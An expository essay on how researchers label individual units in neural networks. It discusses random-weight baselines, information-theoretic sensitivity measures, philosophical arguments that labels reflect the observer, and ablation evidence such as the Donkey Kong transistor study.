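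However, a label can easily outperform a random description. "Moon" would fit the pale round unit much better than "dog", but the more serious alternatives are "round", "pale" and "lamp". The most informative images are those for which these labels imply different activations. A crescent moon should activate a moon detector but not a detector of pale round shapes, and a white plate should do the opposite. A few dozen such images could help more in choosing between the labels than thousands more images of full moons.

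### Untrained networks as a baseline

Some results that look like learning, such as face-selective units, also appear in untrained networks. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named this problem after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number that would pass by chance.

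Correcting for the number of tests solves the salmon's problem, but it doesn't remove every misleading result in a network. Méloux and colleagues therefore propose running the whole analysis again on copies of the network with random weights. If there are *B* random copies, and *m* of them score at least as well as the trained network, then

*p* = (1 + *m*) / (*B* + 1)

With 100 copies, the lowest possible *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough that *p* can fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, and none of them needs training.

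They tried this on probes trained on a whole layer's activations, using 100 random copies each time.

| What the probe predicted | Model | Layers that did significantly better than random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review was positive or negative | BERT | None |
| Each word's part of speech | BERT | Middle layers only |
| The latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160m, a small language model | Final layers |

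In the review test, every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but the random copies also did well. They did so because random layers preserve information about the words, and words such as "awful" are enough to classify many reviews. Without that comparison, many researchers would have taken the trained model's results as evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. The trained model's advantage grew in later layers but never became significant.

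For place names, the random copies kept the trained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words before the first layer. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% by the last random layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better in the final layers. A comparison with guessing would have credited the layers with information that was already in the embeddings.

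These experiments tested whole layers, but researchers could test unit labels the same way, by labelling the units of random copies of the network with the same images, vocabulary and scoring rule. If those labels scored as well as the trained network's, the scores would not be evidence that training had produced the units' selectivity. The response claim could still be true, since even a random unit can respond more to faces than to other things.

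Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison for sparse autoencoder features in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They fitted autoencoders to trained and randomised versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used a language model to describe 100 features from each autoencoder and then to predict, from the descriptions, which words activated each feature. In many settings, especially with larger models, descriptions of features from randomised models scored about as well as those from trained models. *SAEBench* (2025) reports slightly higher scores for a trained model than for a random one.

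Features from randomised models tended to respond to only one or a few words, and did not become more complex in later layers. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. A feature that responds only to the word "the" is easy to describe correctly, so it can get a high score even if the model has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract a feature is, as well as how well its description predicts its activation.

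## The argument that labels belong to the observer

A different set of images or words can change a unit's label while the unit stays the same. Some critics conclude that a label reflects the person who chose it more than the unit. Neuroscientists, philosophers and machine-learning researchers have each defended parts of this argument, which has four premises:

1. A unit's activation correlates with many properties of its inputs.
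2. A labelling method picks one of these properties, and it has to be one that the researcher can see and name.
3. What a unit represents depends on how the rest of the system uses its activation.
4. The labelling method does not examine that use.

The conclusion is that the label describes the observer's choice, not the unit's function. If several names fit the correlations, the way later layers use the unit might show which name is correct, but according to premise 4 the researcher never examines that use.

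McDermott (1976) raised a similar worry in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, which warned AI researchers about "wishful mnemonics". According to Envisioning's *Wishful mnemonics* (2026), these are names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL that researchers give to parts of a program without evidence that the parts do what the words mean. If a researcher called the same part G0034, readers would have to look at what it does. A classifier's output is likewise the same whether people call one of its units "face detector" or "unit 41". But a person who labels a unit has usually seen how it responds, whereas a programmer can name a part before it works at all, so McDermott's warning applies mainly to the step from "responds to faces" to "detects faces".

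### One activation, many properties

Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one, and neuroscientists call them edge detectors. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that such a cell could equally represent the boundary between two objects or a small element of a texture. Its firing carries information about all three, so correlation alone gives no reason to prefer one label.

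Premise 1 is therefore true, but an experiment can often separate the properties. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give the example of a researcher looking for brain activity that represents the ripeness of apples. If the red apples in the experiment tend to be ripe and the green ones do not, activity that represents colour will seem to represent ripeness. The researcher could discover the mistake by including a variety that can be green when ripe.

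They express this with two measures. Let *s* be the property in the label, *r* the response and *n* some other property:

sensitivity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*s*)

conditional sensitivity = *I*(*s*; *r* | *n*) / *H*(*s* | *n*)

*H*(*s*) is the uncertainty about *s* before anyone looks at the response, and *I*(*s*; *r*) is how much the response reduces it. The second measure is defined the same way, but for someone who already knows *n*.

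Suppose a unit is active whenever a picture contains dark spots on a pale oval, and a researcher tests it with 1,000 pictures.

| | Spots, so the unit is active | No spots, so the unit is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 80 | 20 (in profile) |
| Other things | 20 (such as coconuts) | 880 |

"Face" seems a reasonable label for the unit, but "spots on an oval" is a better one. Knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about whether a picture shows a face from 0.469 bits to 0.211, so the unit's sensitivity to faces is (0.469 − 0.211) / 0.469 = 0.55. Its precision and recall for faces are both 0.80. However, someone who already knows whether the picture has spots learns nothing more from the activation about whether it shows a face, so the conditional sensitivity to faces is zero.

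This works only because the collection includes coconuts and profiles. If every face had spots and nothing else did, *H*(*s* | *n*) would be zero and the conditional sensitivity would be undefined. The researcher could not choose between the two names even with a million such pictures. The researcher also has to consider spots as an alternative, because these measures can mislead when the analysis leaves out a relevant feature, as Pohl and colleagues note.

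Brette (2018) makes a more radical objection in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* He argues that when neuroscientists say cells encode a property, the relation between the firing and the property depends on details of the experiment that the firing does not carry. For example, suppose a cell's response is an object's size multiplied by its resemblance to a face. If every object in the experiment has size 2, a response of 6 means a resemblance of 3. For an object of size 3, the same response means a resemblance of 2. The experimenter can interpret the response because they set the size, but another cell that receives only this response cannot.

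Face cells are a real example, because the same firing rate means something different after the code changes at about 100 milliseconds. But other cells may carry the missing information. In a deep network, each later unit takes input from many units, and some of those may track size. Brette's objection is strong against interpreting one unit's activation alone, but much weaker against interpreting it alongside other units' activations.

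### Properties that people can name

To show how much a label can miss, Freiesleben considers a classifier that distinguishes sweaters from shoes. The classifier might use the shapes that define them, or clues that people also use, such as pleats and laces. It might also use a texture typical of sweaters that people ignore, or a background that happens to appear with sweaters in the training images. Any of these could activate a unit for the same photographs, and a person looking at them would probably label the unit "sweater".

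Evidence suggests that networks use patterns that people overlook. Adding noise too faint for people to notice can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Freiesleben cites research by Ilyas and colleagues suggesting that some of the patterns behind such mistakes are reliable clues in ordinary images. A unit that responds to one of these patterns may have a clear and useful role even if no vocabulary has a name for it.

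People can also see a meaning that isn't there. Leavitt and Morcos argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that pictures of what a unit responds to can act as a Rorschach test and reinforce what the researcher already believes. They also describe tests of methods for making saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's answer. Many of the methods produced nearly the same maps after researchers replaced the classifier's weights with random ones. The maps looked sensible because they emphasised edges, which people notice anyway.

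Activation maximization can produce a misleading image even when it works as intended. In an example by Ferenc Huszár that Leavitt and Morcos repeat, a unit responds to random noise, like television static, but activation maximization may produce a plain grey square. This could happen if the unit's activation measures how probable an image is as noise, with each pixel varying around grey. The most probable image is then uniformly grey, although real noise practically never looks like that. A person who saw only the grey square would name the unit after something quite unlike the images that normally activate it.

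Premise 2 is therefore mostly right about how people arrive at names. That doesn't make the names arbitrary, because a chosen name can still predict how a unit responds to new images, which the researcher doesn't control. Dalal and colleagues' program chose "plank, casserole" and "cross_walk" by the same procedure from the same list, but responses to new images counted against the first name and supported the second.

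A name that predicts a unit's activation is not necessarily the only correct one, since a texture with no name might predict the activation better than "sweater" does. "Sweater" would then be an incomplete description of the unit, but still an informative one.

### Whether representation requires use

Premise 3 depends on what "represents" means. Baker and colleagues distinguish three ways researchers use the word. In the broadest sense, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. In a narrower sense, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or in a form the system could use. In the narrowest sense, the system must actually use it.

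Machine-learning researchers often use labels in the broadest sense, and in that sense premise 3 is false. If "face unit" means only that the activation carries information about faces, the label can be correct even if every outgoing weight is zero. The argument does count against the stronger word "detector", and against any explanation of the network's answers that relies on the label.

Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, gave neuroscientists and psychologists short descriptions of brain activity and found that they were generally not confident about whether to call it a representation. Favela and Machery concluded that brain scientists should reform the concept or abandon it. Richmond (2023) replied in a commentary that this conclusion relies on an implausible assumption about how scientific concepts work.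 Since readers may understand "represents" differently, researchers who label a unit should state what they are claiming about it.

*Neural coding* (Brette, 2019) summarises the case for premise 3 with the question "information for whom?" An experimenter can tell from a spike which picture is on the screen, because the experimenter knows about both. The animal has no such outside view, so neuroscientists who say that the brain "decodes" the spike are attributing their own position to the brain.

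Brette also discusses the cells that make the heart beat. They fire faster when an animal runs faster, so by the usual definition they encode running speed. Two commentators who defended neural coding objected that this analysis would be unreasonable, and Brette replied that their definition of a code did not explain why.

*Codes, Functions, and Causes* (Barack and Jaegle, 2019) suggests an explanation, although it responds to a different part of Brette's argument, his claim that a whole organism has functions but its components do not. Barack and Jaegle answer that biologists routinely assign functions to parts, such as circulating blood to the heart and removing toxins to the kidneys. A part can have a function because of what it causes within a larger system, and it can share that system's goals. On this view, heart cells carry information about running speed, but their function is to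 help pump blood. The same distinction separates a network unit that merely correlates with faces from one whose effects on later layers depend on that correlation.

Brette also objects that the brain does not work as a chain from stimulus to code to behaviour. Cells influence each other in loops, and the animal's actions change what it senses next. Barack and Jaegle respond that a system with loops can still contain one-way relations between pairs of parts, and that scientists often approximate such systems successfully in steps. A feedforward image classifier such as AlexNet does not need this defence. Its signals travel only from the pixels to the answer, and the answer does not change the picture, so the chain describes it accurately even if it is wrong for an animal.

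Finally, Brette argues that a code needs a reader who already understands it. Nothing in AlexNet translates an activation of 6 back into the word "face", but a later unit can use the activation without understanding it. If the activation raises the "bow tie" score for pictures of people, and this makes the classifier more accurate, a researcher can describe that use without assuming that any part of the network knows what a face is.

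### Evidence from changing the unit

Pohl and colleagues state the requirement as "Use implies causality." Recording more responses can't establish use, since two things may vary together only because both depend on the picture. For stronger evidence, they cite a 1990 experiment in which Salzman and colleagues stimulated cells that respond most strongly to motion in a particular direction in a monkey's brain. The monkey's reports of motion shifted towards that direction.

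Premise 4 is true of labels from top-activating images, activation maximization and Network Dissection, none of which tests how the unit affects later layers. But researchers can remedy this limitation of the methods with ablation, patching or steering, and the results have supported some labels and counted against others.

Freiesleben's definition of representation requires both kinds of evidence. Part of a model represents a concept if it is active for instances of the concept, and if removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. He considers the evidence that single units meet this standard very weak, and he challenges researchers to show him a network that meets both conditions.

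In one of his arguments, he infers too much from Zhou and colleagues' tests, in which removing a single unit reduced performance on the affected category by only about 8% on average. He concludes that removing all 37 ResNet units that match "airplane" would probably make the network only slightly worse at recognising airplanes. But if those units are redundant, the effect of removing one is a poor guide to the effect of removing all of them, which would have to be tested. In AlexNet, removing ten channels chosen for their importance to a scene reduced performance on it by more than 40 percentage points.

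The same problem arises with the well-known "sentiment neuron", which Radford and colleagues found in a text-predicting network in 2017. The unit's activation followed the sentiment of the text, but Donnelly and Roegiest later removed it and found that the network could detect sentiment almost as well. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* cites this as a reason to doubt that single units have clearly separate roles. However, the unit may still have contributed when it was present.

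Leavitt and Morcos recommend deciding in advance which results would count against a claim. They illustrate this by improving a hypothesis in stages.

| Strength | Hypothesis | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Units selective for particular features are the foundation of how networks work | No result could contradict it |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, networks should contain selective units | Such units could exist without mattering |
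| Average | If accuracy depends on selective units, removing them should reduce it | It doesn't compare single units with combinations of units |
| Strong | Removing units selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity | |

They compare the strong version with a rival hypothesis, that networks rely more on combinations of units. If the rival is right, removing the direction for curves from the layer's activations should impair the network more than removing single units. Either result would be informative, unlike another set of convincing pictures. The strong version could still fail for a network that uses its curve units, if the other curve units compensate when one is removed.

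### The Donkey Kong transistor

Interventions can also produce misleading labels. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated chip from an early Atari games console, which engineers understand completely. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start each game.

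| Effect of removing one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One or two games fail | 385 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

Some transistors were necessary for only one game, so by the usual reasoning one of them might be a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and none is specialised for a game.

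Suppose a transistor is needed only for carrying digits in binary addition. Adding 5 + 2 (101 + 010 = 111) requires no carrying, but adding 5 + 3 (101 + 011 = 1000) does. If *Donkey Kong* is the only one of three games that carries a digit while it starts, removing the transistor will stop that game and leave the other two working. The causal effect is real, but "Donkey Kong" is the wrong name for the transistor, and someone using that name would wrongly expect a fourth game that needs to carry to work without it.

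Recording the transistors' activity was no more reliable. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although the researchers knew these transistors had no direct role in setting that brightness. They suggest that activity and brightness both varied with the stage of the game.

These results are a problem for Freiesleben's definition as well as for simpler ones. A transistor could be most active during *Donkey Kong* and necessary only for that game, and so meet both of his conditions, but still have the wrong label. Similarly, a unit could respond mainly to faces and be necessary only for recognising bow ties, while actually responding to a collar-like shape that the researcher never tested separately.

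The experiment does not show that interventions are useless, because it tested only three games, each of which combines many operations. Jonas and Kording say that the lesions could have been more informative if they had isolated a single function, such as one mathematical operation. In the example above, testing sums instead of games would quickly show that only sums with a carry fail.

Researchers can vary the inputs to a network much more freely than Jonas and Kording varied the games. They can test hundreds of categories, replace a unit's activation with its value for another picture, and predict exactly how the network's answer should change. These tests help them choose between labels. For one channel in AlexNet, "bed" fits better than "youth hostel" because the channel responds to beds and its removal harmed the recognition of bedrooms. Its removal harmed the recognition of youth hostels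 most, which alone might suggest the label "youth hostel".

The chip is also evidence against the idea that parts of a complex system have no correct labels. Engineers call some of its circuits "adders" and "registers", and these names let them predict what the chip will do. The methods failed to find these names partly because the list of tested behaviours did not include "add" or "carry".

### Whether training gives a unit a function

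Training may give a hidden unit the function of detecting faces, even though nobody designed it to do so in the way an engineer designed the chip's adder to add. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* draws on a theory by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a system's "task function" is a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. Such functions are easier to identify in artificial networks than in animals, because training explicitly optimises a known measure of success.

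Suppose training strengthened the weights into and out of unit 41 because its response to faces reduced the classifier's errors. The unit's role in reducing those errors would then be a fact about the network's history, whatever anyone later named the unit. That history would also distinguish it from a face unit in an untrained network, which has the same kind of response.

However, the measure of success applies to the whole network and doesn't specify what any hidden unit is for. Researchers still need interventions to find out how a unit contributes. Language models add a further difficulty because, as Harding points out, they often go through several stages of training with different objectives. A unit might therefore acquire one role while the model learns to predict text and another when developers adapt it to a new task.

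Training can also leave open what a unit's function is. Freiesleben mentions classifiers that tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A unit that responds to snow could reduce errors in such a classifier, and training would strengthen it for that reason. If snow appeared in every training picture of one animal and in none of the other, the unit's function could be described as detecting snow or as distinguishing the two animals, and the training history would fit both descriptions. New pictures can show that the unit responds to snow when neither animal is present, but they can't change which features appeared together in training.

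The reply from training is therefore a good answer to the claim that functions exist only in the observer's mind, but a weaker one to the claim that the observer chooses the label, because more than one label can fit the same training history.

### Information, use and the possibility of error

Harding proposes three criteria for a representation in a language model: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes the same three. Harding presents them as elements that many theories of representation share, not as a complete definition. Use helps to explain a system's successes, and misrepresentation its failures. In one hypothetical example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it misclassified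 "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if something in the model represents parts of speech and can misrepresent them.

Unless misrepresentation is possible, any failure of a label can be explained away. Baker and colleagues consider the fusiform face area's response to an electrical outlet that looks like a face. If the region represents whatever it carries information about, it correctly represents "a face or an outlet". The response counts as a mistake only if we assume that the region's function is something like identifying other people.

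Philosophers disagree about whether this criterion is necessary. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain success or failure. It also objects to defining representation relative to one task, because the resulting claims are less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the criterion redundant for its own purposes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) keeps it, and describes a network that gives a wrong answer because one part misrepresents two inputs as the same. The criterion is useful in practice for unit labels, because a "face detector" that could never be wrong about faces would just be a detector of whatever activates it.

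The face unit that Le and colleagues found in their YouTube network clearly carries information about faces. Let *h*(*p*) be the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability *p*. The share of the uncertainty about faces that the unit's activation removes is then at least

1 − *h*(0.183) / *h*(0.352) = 1 − 0.687 / 0.936 = 0.27

where 0.183 is the unit's error rate and 0.352 is the share of faces in the test set. Like the unit's accuracy, this figure may be somewhat lower for new images.

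The researchers did not test whether the network uses this information. Their search for the unit, their tests with shifted and rotated faces, and the image they generated show only what activates it. Without evidence of use, it is also unclear whether the unit can misrepresent anything. The researchers used its activation to classify the test images, so the mistakes are errors in their classification. Whether the network also made an error depends on what later processing does with the activation.

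Unit 41 responds equally to faces and clocks. To test whether its label belongs to the observer, a researcher could set its activation to zero for photographs of clocks and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

| Result | Interpretation of the unit's response to clocks |
|---|---|
| The classifier stops answering "bow tie" and correctly answers "clock" | An error, because it had made the classifier treat clocks like faces |
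| The classifier can no longer recognise the clocks | Useful information about clocks, so "face" is an incomplete label |
| The answers stay the same | Undecided, because the network may ignore the response or have other units that do the same job |

The first result would justify calling unit 41 a face detector that sometimes makes mistakes, if other tests show that the classifier uses its response to real faces. The second would mean that the unit represents "face or clock". The unit's responses are the same either way, so a label based only on responses can't distinguish the two cases. Once a researcher assigns the label, though, which case holds depends on how the network works, not on the researcher's preference.

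### How much of the argument survives

The full conclusion, that labels describe the observer's choice and not the unit's function, does not follow from the premises. It would require premise 4 to hold for every way of labelling a unit, but that premise holds only for methods that examine only the unit's inputs. A label can also fail a test that the observer expected it to pass, which would be hard to explain if the label described only the observer's choice.

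The argument does support a narrower conclusion, that a label based only on the inputs that activate a unit describes the unit's responses in the words available to the researcher and provides no direct evidence of the unit's function. This applies to the labels from Network Dissection and MILAN, and to GPT-4's explanations of units in GPT-2 XL. Some of these labels may also describe the function correctly, but showing that takes a separate test.

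The observer also has some choice of label even after the best tests. If "face" and "pale oval with two dark spots above a third" predict the same responses and the same effects in every test so far, the results give no reason to prefer the more familiar label. Better tests can reduce this freedom, but they can't remove it for a unit that responds to photographs. A circuit that adds two binary digits has only four possible inputs, so an engineer can check the label "adder" on all of them. There are more than 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers. Researchers can test a label on only a tiny fraction of these, and the images they choose depend on the alternative labels they think of.
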